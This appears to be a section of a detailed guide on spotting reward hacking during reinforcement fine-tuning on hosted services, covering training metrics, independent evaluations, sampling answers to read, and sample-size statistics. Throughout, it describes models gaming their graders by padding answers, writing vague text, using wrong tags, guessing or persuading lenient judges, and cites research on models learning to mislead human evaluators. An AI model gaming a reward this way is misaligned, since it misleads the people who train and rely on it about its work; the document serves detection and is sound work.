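While a job runs, the service charts the average reward, answer length and other averages for each step, which can show a customer when the model's behaviour changed. These averages tend to shift when a model starts exploiting its grader, but they also shift for harmless reasons, and none of them measures whether an answer is right.

Alibaba Cloud, which trains Qwen models for customers, publishes the most detailed advice on these warning signs. Its *Reinforcement learning observability and metrics* lists 121 metrics and gives healthy ranges for the main ones. Its *强化学习开发指南* ("Reinforcement learning development guide") matches eight kinds of exploit to the signals they produce. The table gives each service's names for the main metrics, with a dash where its guides give none. Bedrock's names resemble Nova's. AWS News Feed's *Reinforcement fine-tuning on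 Amazon Bedrock with OpenAI-Compatible APIs* (2026) lists critic_rewards_mean, actor_entropy and response_length_mean.

| Signal | OpenAI and Azure | Amazon Nova | SageMaker multi-turn | Alibaba Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward | train_reward_mean | critic/rewards/mean | rollout/reward/mean | critic/rewards/mean |
| Validation reward | valid_reward_mean | val-score/rewards/mean@1 | val/reward/mean | validation/data/reward/mean@1 |
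| Output length | completion_tokens_mean | response_length/mean | rollout/tokens/response_max | trajectory/response_length/mean |
| Reasoning tokens | train_reasoning_tokens_mean | — | — | — |
| Parts of the reward | One reward per grader | Optional component metrics | Customer's own metrics | trace/reward_metrics |
| Policy entropy | — | actor/entropy | — | actor/entropy |
| Errors | sample_parse_error_mean and others | response/aborted_ratio | — | trace/success_rate/reward |
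| Turns and tool calls | — | — | rollout/turns/mean | trajectory/num_turns/mean, trace/tool_call_count |
| Same-score groups | — | — | analysis/zero_adv_groups | — |

### A healthy run on Bedrock

AWS illustrates healthy training with a Bedrock run on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with numerical answers. Training reward rose from about 0.5 to 0.8–0.9. Validation reward climbed steeply for about 40 steps, then levelled off near 0.88. The average answer shrank from roughly 625 tokens (words or parts of words) to about 400, and policy entropy stayed between 0.8 and 1.1. AWS concludes that the model was generalizing, reasoning more efficiently and still exploring. AWS News Feed summarizes another GSM8K example, in which reward rose from 0.56 to 0.85–0.97.

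AWS's interpretation is believable mainly because the task lets the grader compare a number with a reference, which leaves little to exploit. If the grader were a lenient judging model, the same four curves could come from a model that had learned to skip the work and write a short answer the grader would accept.

An average reward of 0.88 also doesn't necessarily mean that 88% of answers were right. In the same post, AWS suggests that a response with partly correct reasoning but a wrong final answer might earn 0.8. If every wrong answer earned that much, an average of 0.88 would mean that only 40% were right. AWS doesn't say that the GSM8K run used this scheme, but a customer who used the scheme would need to count correct answers separately.

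### Output length

Response length charts can reveal padding. AWS tells customers to suspect it if lengths "explode" while rewards increase. It accepts gradual growth on reasoning tasks and gradual shrinkage too, but says a sudden spike usually means a loop or a failure. Alibaba Cloud looks for rapid, linear growth in length together with stalled or falling validation reward.

Longer answers alone are a poor warning sign because reasoning models can write far more as they improve. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model trained with GRPO and rule-based rewards. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% while its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands.

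The training formula can also lengthen answers without any encouragement from the grader. GRPO in its original form divides each answer's contribution to the update by the answer's length, so each token receives

push per token = advantage / length

When an advantage of −1 is divided by answer length, each token of a 400-token wrong answer gets −0.0025, and each token of a 1,600-token wrong answer gets about −0.0006. The penalty per token is only a quarter as large for the longer answer, so wrong answers tend to grow longer. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) analyzed this bias in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. When they removed both the division by length and GRPO's scaling by standard deviation, wrong answers grew much less and accuracy did not drop.

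A service that says it uses GRPO may or may not have kept the original formula's division of each answer's loss by its length. Customers who can export answers should therefore chart the length of high-scoring and low-scoring answers separately. Growth mainly among low-scoring answers suggests that the division is the cause. If high-scoring answers are growing, someone has to read them to find out whether the model is reasoning more or padding more.

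Many exploits don't lengthen answers. The model that learned to write only "Solution" would have produced a falling length curve, like the healthy GSM8K run. If a model added a ten-token claim of expert approval to half of its 400-token answers, the average length would rise by five tokens, or about 1%. That is much less than the 36% change that occurred for harmless reasons in the GSM8K run.

Averages can also miss an exploit because they exclude some answers. Alibaba Cloud offers a length metric that excludes aborted rollouts, which include answers of zero length. If a model learned to submit nothing, the aborted ratio would rise, but the length of the remaining answers might look normal.

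A length curve can also flatten because answers are hitting the token limit. AWS advises raising the limit if more than 5% of rollouts reach it.

### Reasoning tokens

OpenAI and Azure chart how many tokens a reasoning model uses before it answers. A steep fall in this number while reward rises may mean that the model has found a shortcut and no longer works through the question, or that it has learned to solve the task efficiently. OpenAI says the average often changes drastically during training, and Microsoft says it typically rises and falls, so movement in either direction is weak evidence of grader exploitation.

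If the customer has token counts for individual prompts, it may help to compare easy prompts with hard ones. A model that is still doing the task would probably use more tokens on the hard prompts, while one that writes the same vague sentence everywhere probably wouldn't.

Padding in the visible answer can also be hard to see in total token counts, because they include reasoning. In OpenAI's sample log record, the model used an average of 3,376 tokens per answer. Judging by the record's totals, the visible text averaged 107 tokens at most. If padding doubled that text, total length would rise by only about 3%. Customers should therefore measure the visible answer separately, which they can do in a code grader.

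### The gap between training and validation reward

When the same grader scores both training and validation prompts, a widening gap between the scores is better evidence of overfitting than of exploitation. Alibaba Cloud treats divergence as a sign of hacking, but it also requires customers to monitor validation with a measure from a different source than the training reward. It describes using the same judge and prompt for both as self-deception. When the measures come from different sources, a widening gap is much stronger evidence of exploitation.

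Customers who instead use identical grading logic for both, as SkillsMP's copy of Microsoft's skill advises, will mostly be measuring overfitting.

The training and validation prompts may differ in difficulty. In OpenAI's sample record, validation reward is about 0.25 higher than training reward, and the model used far fewer reasoning tokens on validation prompts. A change in the gap between the two rewards is therefore more informative than the size of the gap at one step.

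Faulty data can also make the training and validation reward curves diverge. AWS trained an agent on an aircraft-inspection task from SOP-Bench. Training reward stalled around 3.7 out of 5.0, validation reward fell, and the trained model did worse than the original on the external benchmark. Using the agent's transcripts, AWS found that the prompt's worked example left out a field the reference data required and wrapped the answer in a different tag from the one the evaluation required. After AWS fixed the example and dropped the field the model couldn't answer, both curves rose.

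Nova's optional adaptive curriculum feature can create a gap between training and validation reward even in a healthy run. According to AWS, it favours prompts with a predicted pass rate of about 50% and excludes those the model has consistently mastered. Training reward therefore tends to stay near the middle of its range while validation reward rises. The feature could also hide an exploit, because a prompt on which the model always fools the grader would count as mastered and drop out of training.

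Some customers have no validation curve to compare. AWS doesn't support validation data during Nova training on HyperPod, its managed computing clusters, and tells customers to run separate evaluation jobs.

### One part of a combined grader rising alone

A combined reward can rise while the part the customer cares about most gets worse. If the explanation score in the security questionnaire rises from 0.25 to 0.75 and the label score falls from 0.8 to 0.7, the combined reward still rises from 0.525 to 0.725. Plotting the two scores separately would show the drop. Alibaba Cloud lists gains confined to one sub-score among its main signs of reward hacking.

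In a healthy run, one part of the reward may rise first because it is easier to learn. Formatting often improves before accuracy, and a part that starts near its maximum has little room to rise. Flat curves are more worrying if the other parts stay flat long after the first has levelled off, and so are falling ones. When one part falls sharply while validation reward rises, Alibaba Cloud attributes the fall to too low a weight on that part.

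A reward component whose score stays flat during training may be broken, as the correctness score was in AWS's Nova Forge project. Customers should run a few known answers through that component before concluding that the model is the problem.

If a judging model returns only a total score, as in OpenAI's medical tutorial, the customer can't chart the score's components. With separate graders for exact matches and overlapping terms, OpenAI could have checked whether the gain came mainly from the overlap points.

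### Sudden jumps in reward

A lasting jump in reward can mean that an exploit has spread through the model's answers, or that the model has learned a required format. For example, if a model already solves 70% of problems but leaves out the tag the parser needs, its reward can rise from near 0 to 0.7 once it starts adding the tag.

Smaller jumps are often noise. Suppose a model's average reward per prompt has a standard deviation of 0.4 across prompts. With 32 different prompts at each step, the difference between two steps has a standard error of about 0.10, so swings of 0.2 are not unusual. With 128 prompts, the standard error is about 0.05. Mixing tasks can add variation. When AWS trained one agent on all the SOP-Bench tasks together, the tasks competed and the reward fluctuated.

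A real exploit may spread for a long time before the average reward rises noticeably. Suppose it starts in one answer in 10,000, earns 0.4 more reward than an honest answer, and its odds grow by a factor of 1.2 at each step. After 25 steps it appears in about 1% of answers and has added only 0.004 to the average reward. After 50 steps it appears in nearly half and has added about 0.19. The customer would see a rapid rise only in the second half of this period.

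The maximum reward, which Nova reports as critic/rewards/max, can give an earlier warning if the exploit scores higher than any honest answer, because a single exploiting answer raises the maximum for that step. This works best for additive rewards with room above normal scores. If honest answers already reach the maximum of 1, the curve can't rise.

### Policy entropy

Policy entropy measures how varied the model's choices are as it writes. If AWS uses natural logarithms, an entropy between 0.8 and 1.1 is equivalent to choosing among two or three equally likely tokens at each point. AWS expects entropy to decline gently to a stable plateau, and treats a sharp drop to near zero as a sign that the model has collapsed into repeating one response. Alibaba Cloud describes the same drop happening within a few dozen steps, along with a false rise in reward and repetitive, template-like answers.

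A model's outputs can also become less varied because it has learned the task, for example when the right output is a single label. Fixed text also lowers average entropy. If half of each answer becomes a standard disclaimer with almost no entropy, the average roughly halves even if the rest is as varied as before.

Normal entropy doesn't rule out exploitation, because some exploits allow varied outputs. A model can write vague security explanations in hundreds of ways, and a padded diagnosis can include a different list of treatments each time. Entropy is more useful for detecting fixed phrases and repeated openers.

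Alibaba Cloud also charts KL divergence from the starting model. It treats 0.01 to 0.05 as healthy and associates values that stay above 0.1 with garbled or repetitive output. A high value could expose gibberish that a judge scores well, but KL divergence may stay in the healthy range if the exploit is fluent and close to the model's usual style.

### Grader and parsing errors

Error charts count the answers that the grader couldn't read or score. If errors and reward rise together, the model may have found outputs that break the grader and still earn credit, such as a neutral score of 0.5. OpenAI says a small percentage of parsing errors is normal, especially early in training. Network faults and service outages can also raise error rates without a change in the model.

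How the service handles failed rollouts affects the reward curve. Alibaba Cloud retries rollouts that the customer's code marks as failed and eventually discards them, and warns that overusing this status makes the training set easier. Suppose 20% of prompts are hard and average a reward of 0.2, while the others average 0.7, for an overall average of 0.6. If the hard prompts keep timing out and the service drops them, the reported reward rises to 0.7 even though the model has learned nothing.

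A zero error count is only mildly reassuring, since a mismatched field name can fail silently.

OpenAI's sample record has a smaller discrepancy. The overall training reward is 0.4216, but the score from the job's only grader is 0.4471. The numbers fit a batch of 510 answers in which the grader scored 501 and the service counted the other nine as −1 each. The record's grader error counts are all zero, so customers should compare the number of answers sampled with the number scored, as well as watching error rates.

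### Tool calls and turns per task

For agents, Alibaba Cloud treats a surge or collapse in tool calls as a warning sign when task success also falls. According to AWS, rewarding tool calls teaches an agent to make as many as it can. The turn penalties described earlier can lead it to make fewer.

Fewer turns can also be an improvement. InfoQ reports that OpenAI's RFT for agents shortened the longest runs and, in some cases, led agents to call tools in parallel. An agent that makes six lookups one at a time and then answers takes seven turns. If it makes all six at once, it takes two turns but still makes six calls. Charting both turns and tool calls distinguishes an agent that works in parallel from one that has stopped looking things up.

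The limit on turns can distort the average reward. AWS suggests allowing about one and a half times as many turns as a person would need. It also advises tracking completion separately from correctness. An agent that starts guessing will finish more often, so the transcripts are worth reading if the completion rate rises while correctness stays flat.

### Groups whose answers all score the same

SageMaker's multi-turn service reports the number of groups in which every answer gets the same score as `analysis/zero_adv_groups`. These tied groups give GRPO no training signal. The count can rise because an exploit has taken over, but also because the model has mastered the task. If a model succeeds 95% of the time, all the answers in a group of eight will succeed about 66% of the time. Ties at zero usually mean that the task is too hard or the grader is broken, and AWS reports the share of zero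 scores separately.

The score at which groups tie can help distinguish these cases. A model that has mastered the security questionnaire should tie near 1.0, while one that attaches a vague sentence to correct labels would tie at 0.625. SageMaker reports the mean reward for all groups and for the untied ones, so a customer can work out the mean for tied groups. If t is the share of groups that tie,

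tied mean = (overall mean − (1 − t) × untied mean) / t

With an overall mean of 0.60, an untied mean of 0.5625 and 60% of groups tied, the tied groups average 0.625. That average might also come from a mixture of groups tied at 1.0 and groups tied at 0, so the customer should check the share of zero scores. The customer should also read some tied answers, because an exploit that earns full marks would produce the same scores as mastery.

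### How often the alarms are right

None of the guides from OpenAI, Microsoft, AWS or Alibaba Cloud gives a hit rate or false-alarm rate for these signs. Measuring these rates would take many runs, including healthy ones, and an independent check of which runs contained an exploit. The eight runs by Wang and colleagues described earlier are too few, since only two stayed free of exploits. A rule that wrongly flagged half of all healthy runs would still have a one-in-four chance of flagging neither of them.

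The exploits in earlier sections show only roughly what each alarm would catch. An alarm for growing answer length would have caught the padded diagnoses, but not the one-word openers or the agent that guessed on its first turn. The agent that dropped a required answer tag might have left no unusual pattern on any chart, since its reward simply rose.

Watching more signals catches more exploits but also raises more false alarms. If each of the nine signals in this section independently flagged 10% of healthy runs, 61% of healthy runs would trigger at least one. An alarm is therefore a good reason to read answers from the steps where the curve changed, but it isn't enough by itself to justify cancelling a job.

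Customers can investigate an alarm only if they have kept the model's answers. Alibaba Cloud recommends turning off tracing for large production runs to save money, but this removes the transcripts, tool-call details and customer-defined curves. The length and entropy charts would still work, but if they changed, the customer would have no record of what the model was writing at the time.

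## Comparing grader reward with an independent evaluation

Training curves can show that a model's behaviour has changed. To find out whether its answers got better, a customer needs a second measure whose mistakes differ from the grader's.

### Five measures, ranked by independence

The table starts with the measure that has most in common with the training grader and ends with the one that has least.

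| Measure | What it shares with the grader | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same grader on new prompts | Everything except the prompts | Overfitting | Exploits that work on any prompt |
| Stricter scorer on the same answers | Reference answers | Lenient parsing, generous partial credit | Wrong reference answers |
| Different judging model | The rubric, unless the customer rewrites it | Quirks of one judge, such as passing empty text | Gaps in the rubric, weaknesses common to many judges |
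| Expert labels | Sometimes the experts' own blind spots | Bad rubrics, wrong references, invented facts | Problems that the test prompts don't bring out |
| Results in use | Very little | Test prompts unlike real ones, correct but useless answers | Errors that users don't notice |

For a task with checkable answers, the stricter scorer is usually the best place to start. It is very inexpensive because it rescores answers the customer already has. Both programs score the same text, so sampling luck can't explain a disagreement. If the grader accepts 80 of 100 answers and the strict scorer accepts 62 of those 80, someone can read the 18 it rejected.

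A different judging model needs more care, because its error rate can change as the trained model's answers change. Suppose it passes 95% of good answers and 20% of bad ones. The true share of good answers is then

good share = (pass rate − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20)

A pass rate of 76% before training means that about 75% of answers are good. If the pass rate rises to 80% after training, the formula estimates that 80% are good. But if the bad answers have become more persuasive and the judge now passes 35% of them, only 75% are good, and the model has barely improved. This is a realistic worry, because Mahmoud and colleagues saw a weak judge's errors grow during training. The customer should have experts label a sample of answers from before training and another from after, and estimate the judge's error rates separately for each.

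Expert labels can expose faults that every automatic measure built on the same rubric would repeat. In the security questionnaire, an analyst might notice that the rubric rewards an encryption standard the company no longer uses. The analyst should see the old and new models' answers in shuffled order, without the grader's scores or any sign of which model wrote each one.

Results in use might include the share of answers that staff rewrite before sending them to a client. This measure has the least in common with the grader, but it can still miss serious errors. For example, a client who asks about encryption can't tell that the model invented the standard it cited. The mix of incoming questions also changes from month to month, so randomly splitting them between the two models is better than comparing this month with last month.

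### Amazon's SOP-Bench runs

In AWS's July 2026 SageMaker post, the run with the overly flexible answer parser is the clearest published example of a reward and an external score moving in opposite directions.

SOP-Bench reads the agent's final answer only from a tag named `final_output`, but AWS's reward function also accepted `final_response`. As the model stopped using `final_output`, its reward rose and its benchmark score fell.

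AWS gives no figures for this run, so it isn't clear how large the fall was or when it started. It also isn't clear whether the agent got worse at the procedures, because an agent that filled in every field correctly but used the wrong tag would score zero. Scoring the fields separately from the tag would show where the errors were.

The benchmark score also fell in the aircraft-inspection run, where reward stalled near 3.7 out of 5. The agent was following a faulty worked example in the prompt, which is a data fault and not an exploit. A low external score therefore shows that something is wrong, and the grader is a more likely cause if reward is high at the same time.

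After AWS corrected the example and dropped the unanswerable field, a fine-tuned GPT-OSS 20B's task success on the external benchmark rose 13 percent, and its per-field accuracy rose about 16 percent. AWS says this confirms that its reward function aligns with the evaluation.

The result is encouraging, but AWS leaves out details that a reader would need to judge it:

- **The starting score.** If the original model succeeded on 40% of tasks, a 13 percent relative gain would take it to about 45%, while a gain of 13 percentage points would take it to 53%.
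- **The prompt used for the original model.** Correcting the worked example could have raised the original model's score without any training. A fair comparison would give both models the corrected prompt and score them on the same fields.
- **The number of test tasks.** Without it, nobody can work out how much of the gain might be chance.

### Amazon's conflicting advice on validation reward

AWS treats flat validation reward as a sign of hacking, which conflicts with its warning that an evaluation using the same reward function can't expose a lenient parser. The warning is the better guide to AWS's tag run, because if validation used the same parser, it would also have accepted the wrong tag, and training and validation reward would both have risen. A customer relying on the rule would have found nothing wrong. In the aircraft-inspection run, where validation reward fell, the same customer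 might have spent days looking for an exploit that didn't exist.

The rule works if an independent scorer produces the validation score. AWS describes how to do this on SageMaker. The customer sets up a copy of the agent with the strict metric as its reward function, then runs an evaluation job on that copy.

The job's success threshold also needs attention. According to AWS's *Model evaluation*, a rollout counts as a success if its reward is at least 1, unless the customer changes the threshold. AWS's aircraft-inspection reward went up to 5, so with the default threshold an agent could earn a fifth of the maximum reward and still count as successful.

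The job can also report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. Pass@k can stay high even when the success rate per attempt drops sharply. If that rate falls from 70% to 50%, and attempts are independent, pass@4 falls only from 99% to 94%, while pass^4 falls from 24% to 6%. For a product that gives each user one answer, pass@1 is the natural measure.

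Evaluation jobs run at temperature 0 by default, which makes the model's answers as predictable as possible. This can change the score as well as the noise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the example of a model answering true-or-false questions, where its chance of being right varies evenly from one-third to 1 across questions. The model averages 67% at normal temperature and 75% at temperature 0, without learning anything. Customers should test at the temperature they will use in production.

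AWS also suggests checking before training that no answer from the untrained model scores higher on the reward than on the external evaluation. Taken literally, this would rule out AWS's own partial-credit reward, which gives 0.83 to an answer with five of six fields right, while the benchmark gives it 0. It is more useful to check only the answers that receive full reward. If any of those fail the external evaluation, the reward function is accepting answers it shouldn't.

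### How many test prompts a comparison needs

Even a fully independent score is partly luck, because a different set of test prompts would have given a different result. For a success rate p measured on n prompts, the usual 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If a model succeeds on 70 of 100 prompts before training, its score has a margin of error of about 9 points either way. If it succeeds on 75 after training, the 5-point gain isn't enough to show that training helped. Both scores are uncertain, so the difference between them has a margin of about 12 points when they are treated as results from separate sets of prompts. The true change could easily be zero or negative.

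The comparison becomes more precise if both models answer the same prompts and the customer compares them prompt by prompt. Prompts that both models get right, or both get wrong, then add nothing to the difference. Suppose training fixed 10 of the 100 answers and broke 5. If g is the share of prompts gained and l the share lost, the margin on the difference is

margin = 1.96 × √((g + l − (g − l)²) / n)

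That comes to about 7.5 points. Pairing has cut the margin by more than a third at no extra cost, but a 5-point difference still isn't convincing. If training had no real effect, 15 changed answers would split 10 to 5 or more unevenly, in either direction, about 30% of the time.

The table shows how the margins shrink with more prompts, assuming the same success rates and the same shares of fixed and broken answers.

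| Test prompts | Margin on one 70% score | Margin on the difference, unpaired | Margin on the difference, paired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.0 points | ±12.4 points | ±7.5 points |
| 500 | ±4.0 points | ±5.5 points | ±3.4 points |
| 1,000 | ±2.8 points | ±3.9 points | ±2.4 points |

With 1,000 prompts, an observed 5-point gain is clear with or without pairing. A customer would need about 460 paired prompts, or about 1,250 prompts per model without pairing, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of that size. Detecting smaller gains takes far more prompts. In Miller's example, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions even with pairing.

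Pairing helps most when the two models mostly succeed and fail on the same prompts, as a model and its fine-tuned version often do. If training had fixed 20 answers and broken 15, the margin of error on 100 prompts would be 11.6 points, hardly better than without pairing. The number of broken answers is also useful, because a model that fixes 20 answers and breaks 15 has changed much more than its net gain of 5 suggests.

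The usual formula also slightly overstates precision on small test sets. In simulations from *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), its 95% intervals on 100 questions contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The formula fails completely when a model gets every question right or every question wrong, because it then gives a margin of error of zero. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which common statistics software can calculate, or a simple Bayesian one. For a score of 20 out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%.

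### Sampling several answers to each prompt

A customer who can't find more test prompts can sample several answers to each existing prompt and average the scores. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that chance variation in the models' answers typically matters more in paired comparisons than the choice of test questions, so averaging can help considerably. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

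This takes little work when a program does the scoring. When experts label the answers, they have to read every extra one, and their time is usually better spent on new prompts.

The extra answers don't count as extra prompts. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a Microsoft paper on the ThinkingBox agent benchmark, reports results from running each model 20 times on each of 507 tasks. One model succeeded in 51.7% of its 10,140 attempts. Treating those attempts as independent would give a standard error of 0.5 points, but the paper calculates the error across tasks and gets 1.56 points. The same problem arises if a customer's test set contains ten rewordings of each question.

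Errors of this kind seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If so, a reported margin of error of 9 points should be between 15 and 22.5 points.

Software can do most of this arithmetic. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that estimates how many prompts a test needs and accounts for repeated answers. The library also corrects for testing many models at once, which matters when a customer compares several checkpoints. If five checkpoints are no better than the original and each comparison has a 5% false-positive rate, there is up to a 25% chance that at least one looks like an improvement.

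More prompts reduce noise, but they don't make a measure more independent. With 10,000 validation prompts, the score from AWS's lenient parser would have been precise to within a point, but it would still have measured the wrong thing.

### Reports from customers and outside testers

Few published cases include both the training reward and an independent score. VentureBeat's *You can now fine-tune your enterprise's own version of OpenAI's o4-mini* lists results from OpenAI's early RFT customers. SafetyKit, which moderates content, raised its F1 score from 86% to 90% in production. F1 combines the share of violations a system finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. Ambience Healthcare's model for assigning medical billing codes scored 12 points above physicians on a test set labelled by an expert panel.

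These measures are well chosen because production results and expert labels are the two most independent kinds. But the summaries omit training rewards, so they can't show whether reward overstated the gains. Ambience's comparison with physicians also doesn't show how much training helped, because the untrained model may already have outperformed them. Other results are harder to classify. Runloop reports a 12% improvement in generating code for Stripe's payments software, using graders that check the code's syntax and structure. If the same graders measured that improvement, it is closer to a validation reward than to an independent evaluation.

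Jesson's *Is OpenAI's Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (RFT) Worth It?* describes an outside test with a better design. For TensorZero, which makes tools for language-model applications, Jesson trained o4-mini on three tasks using judging models as graders, then measured success with separate benchmark checks. The trained model did better than the original at extracting names from text and completing tasks in a command-line terminal. It did worse on a simulated retail customer-service task, where the benchmark checks the final state of the order database.

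Grader scores could be too high or too low compared with the success measures. On the extraction task, an answer that missed one or two names could earn 0.75, although success required finding them all. On the terminal task, the rubric gave at most 0.5 to a working solution that used an interactive text editor or didn't combine commands when appropriate.

Jesson's summary compares success and cost, not reward, so it doesn't show whether exploitation caused the customer-service result. Overfitting is at least as likely, because the training data came from two conversations, split into 23 model calls. The jobs that produced gains were similarly small, with 10 examples for extraction and two conversations for the terminal task. The extraction job had only two validation examples, so one answer going from 0 to 1 would have moved the validation reward by half a point. The test was much larger,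 with 500 tasks that Jesson ran five times each.

*ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, although the Microsoft team ran the training itself instead of using a hosted RFT service. The benchmark checks what an agent did to the records in a simulated business, so the agent can't earn credit just by claiming success. After 50 steps of training on other tasks, the number of tasks that Qwen3.8-27B passed on all 20 attempts rose from 38 to 107. In one task, the untrained model changed a hotel booking without the required manager's approval in 15 of 20 attempts, while the trained model left the booking alone every time.

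Average success rose from 51.7% to 60.8%. Even without pairing, the paper's standard errors give a margin of about 4.5 points on that 9-point gain, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The result is strong evidence that the model learned something that carries over to new tasks. But the same kind of check supplied both the training reward and the test score. If these checks generally don't examine some kind of record, the trained model could be damaging those records without losing points.

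Case reports also can't show how often exploitation happens. Companies have more reason to publish successes than failures, and providers choose failures that illustrate a lesson. A failure also becomes a case report only if an evaluation detected it. AWS discovered the dropped tag because its benchmark read only one of the two tags. If the benchmark had accepted both, AWS could have published the same run as a success. In many cases, the grader, the prompt and the data also changed together, which makes it hard to tell which change helped.

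## Reading sampled outputs during and after training

An independent score can show that a model's answers haven't improved, but someone has to read them to find out what the model is doing instead of the task. How much a customer can read depends on the service.

### What each service lets customers read

OpenAI attached an evaluation to every RFT job. Each validation step added a run containing the prompts, the model's answers and the grader's outputs, so customers could compare early and late answers to the same prompts. The runs covered only the validation set, so an exploit confined to certain kinds of training prompt might never have appeared in them.

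Azure's linked evaluation gives customers much the same view at each checkpoint while the job runs. Before Microsoft added it, customers could evaluate an RFT job only after it had finished, so reward hacking could waste the whole run (Lee, 2025, *What's New in Azure AI Foundry Finetuning*).

SageMaker's multi-turn service records far more. According to AWS's *Training job submission*, the service stores every training rollout as a trace containing each prompt and response, the tool calls and their results, and the final reward. The customer has to connect the job to an MLflow app to get these traces.

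For debugging low rewards, AWS also suggests checking the traces for incoherent responses, failing tool calls, loops and truncated text. A successful exploit earns high rewards, so a customer who reads only low-reward traces would likely miss it.

Bedrock shows the least by default. AWS's *Monitor your RFT training job* (2026) describes graphs of reward, loss and accuracy but no sampled answers. However, customers can write the reward function as their own Lambda code for Nova and, according to *Setting up reward functions for open-weight models*, for open-weight models. That code receives the answers it scores, so a few extra lines could log each prompt, answer, score and time. If the code calls a judging model, AWS suggests having the judge return its reasoning with the score, which would help a reader see why a bad answer passed. The customer needs to add this logging before the job starts.

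| Service | Answers a customer can read | Reasoning text | Setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, through Evals | Validation answers at each validation step | Token counts only | None |
| Azure | Evaluation answers at each checkpoint | Token counts only | None |
| SageMaker multi-turn | Every training rollout | Shown if the model produces it | MLflow app |
| Bedrock | Whatever the reward function logs | Only if the function receives it | Logging code |

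### What hidden reasoning conceals

OpenAI doesn't show customers o4-mini's raw reasoning. In OpenAI's sample log record, nearly all of the tokens the model wrote were reasoning, so a customer could read only a small fraction of its output.

This matters most when an answer is short. If the model labels a security question "yes", the reader can't tell whether it worked through the policy or learned that most labels are "yes". The reader also can't see whether the model considered what the grader would accept.

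A customer can get some of this information by changing the prompt. Suppose the prompt includes the security policy, which requires multi-factor authentication. The customer could edit the policy to say that the company doesn't use multi-factor authentication, then ask the question again. If the model still answers "yes", it isn't using the policy, whatever its hidden reasoning contains.

Visible reasoning makes this easier but doesn't settle the matter, because a model's written reasoning can leave out what actually determined its answer.

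### Choosing which answers to read

A random sample and a targeted sample find different problems, so a customer should read both. One workable plan for a checkpoint is 120 answers:

1. **60 random answers**, each to a different prompt. Only this group can show how common a problem is.
2. **The 20 answers with the highest reward.** Exploits that outscore honest work will collect here.
3. **The 20 answers whose reward rose most since the base model.** These show what training taught the model to do differently.
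4. **20 answers on which the grader and the independent evaluation disagree.** AWS recommends comparing what the reward credited with what the evaluation scored.

The third group can catch exploits that the second misses. In the security questionnaire, a correct label with a vague explanation scores 0.625, well below the 1.0 for a full answer, so it wouldn't be among the highest-scoring outputs. But it would stand out on a prompt where the base model scored 0.

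To measure the rise, the customer should average several base-model answers to each prompt. With single answers and a pass/fail grader, a model that was right half the time both before and after training would appear to go from 0 to 1 on a quarter of the prompts by chance.

In the fourth group, answers that passed the grader but failed the evaluation are more likely to be exploits. A few answers with the opposite results are also worth including because they can reveal that the grader is too harsh.

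As with expert labels, the reader should see the prompt, the answer and any source documents, but not the reward, the checkpoint or why the answer was chosen for review. The OpenAI and Azure evaluations show grades with the answers, so it is safer to export the text to a spreadsheet, mix in some base-model answers and reveal the scores only after the reader has marked everything.

After this blind reading, the customer can compare answers to the same prompts across checkpoints. Training batches change from step to step, so the customer needs to run a fixed set of perhaps 20 prompts through the base model and several checkpoints. AWS makes this easy on SageMaker by saving a usable checkpoint at every training step. Reading the answers in order can reveal gradual changes that no single answer would. A long diagnosis may look thorough on its own, but it looks like padding when the answers have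 grown over five checkpoints from a single drug name to a whole treatment plan. The comparison also shows roughly when the behaviour began, so the customer knows where to look on the training charts.

### How many answers to read

Suppose a fraction p of the model's answers contain an exploit. One random answer misses it with probability 1 − p, and n independent answers all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of catching at least one example is therefore

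1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Share of answers with the exploit | Chance with 30 readings | Chance with 59 readings | Readings for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | 99.8% | 29 |
| 5% | 79% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 26% | 45% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 3% | 6% | 2,995 |

A customer needs to read about 3/p random answers to have a 95% chance of seeing an exploit that appears in a fraction p of answers. So if a customer reads 60 random answers and finds nothing wrong, the exploit could still be in up to about 5% of the model's answers.

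The answers a customer reads need to come from different prompts. If an exploit appears in every answer to 5% of prompts and nowhere else, a customer who reads one answer to each of 56 prompts has a 94% chance of seeing it. Reading eight answers to each of seven prompts also means reading 56 answers, but the chance is only 30%.

Targeted sampling helps by raising p, the share of answers containing the exploit, among the answers the customer reads. Suppose a log holds 10,000 answers, 100 of which contain an exploit, and 80 of those 100 are among the 1,000 highest-scoring answers. The exploit's share is then 1% overall but 8% in the top group. Reading 30 random answers from the whole log gives a 26% chance of finding the exploit, while reading 30 from the top group gives a 92% chance. If the exploit earned middling scores and never reached the top group, even reading that whole group would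 not reveal it.

The formula also assumes that the reader recognizes an exploit on sight. If the reader recognizes it only with probability r, the chance of catching it falls to

1 − (1 − pr)ⁿ

With p at 5% and r at one-half, 59 readings give a 78% chance instead of 95%, and reaching 95% takes 119 readings. Even these figures are optimistic, because they depend on misses being independent. A reader who is mistaken about the policy will miss the same error every time, so reading more answers won't help.

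### How often do answers fool human readers?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people recognize a model's wrong answers before and after RLHF training. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards a model for answers that people are predicted to like. The researchers trained small models on two tasks, and evaluators judged answers without knowing whether they came from the original model or the trained one.

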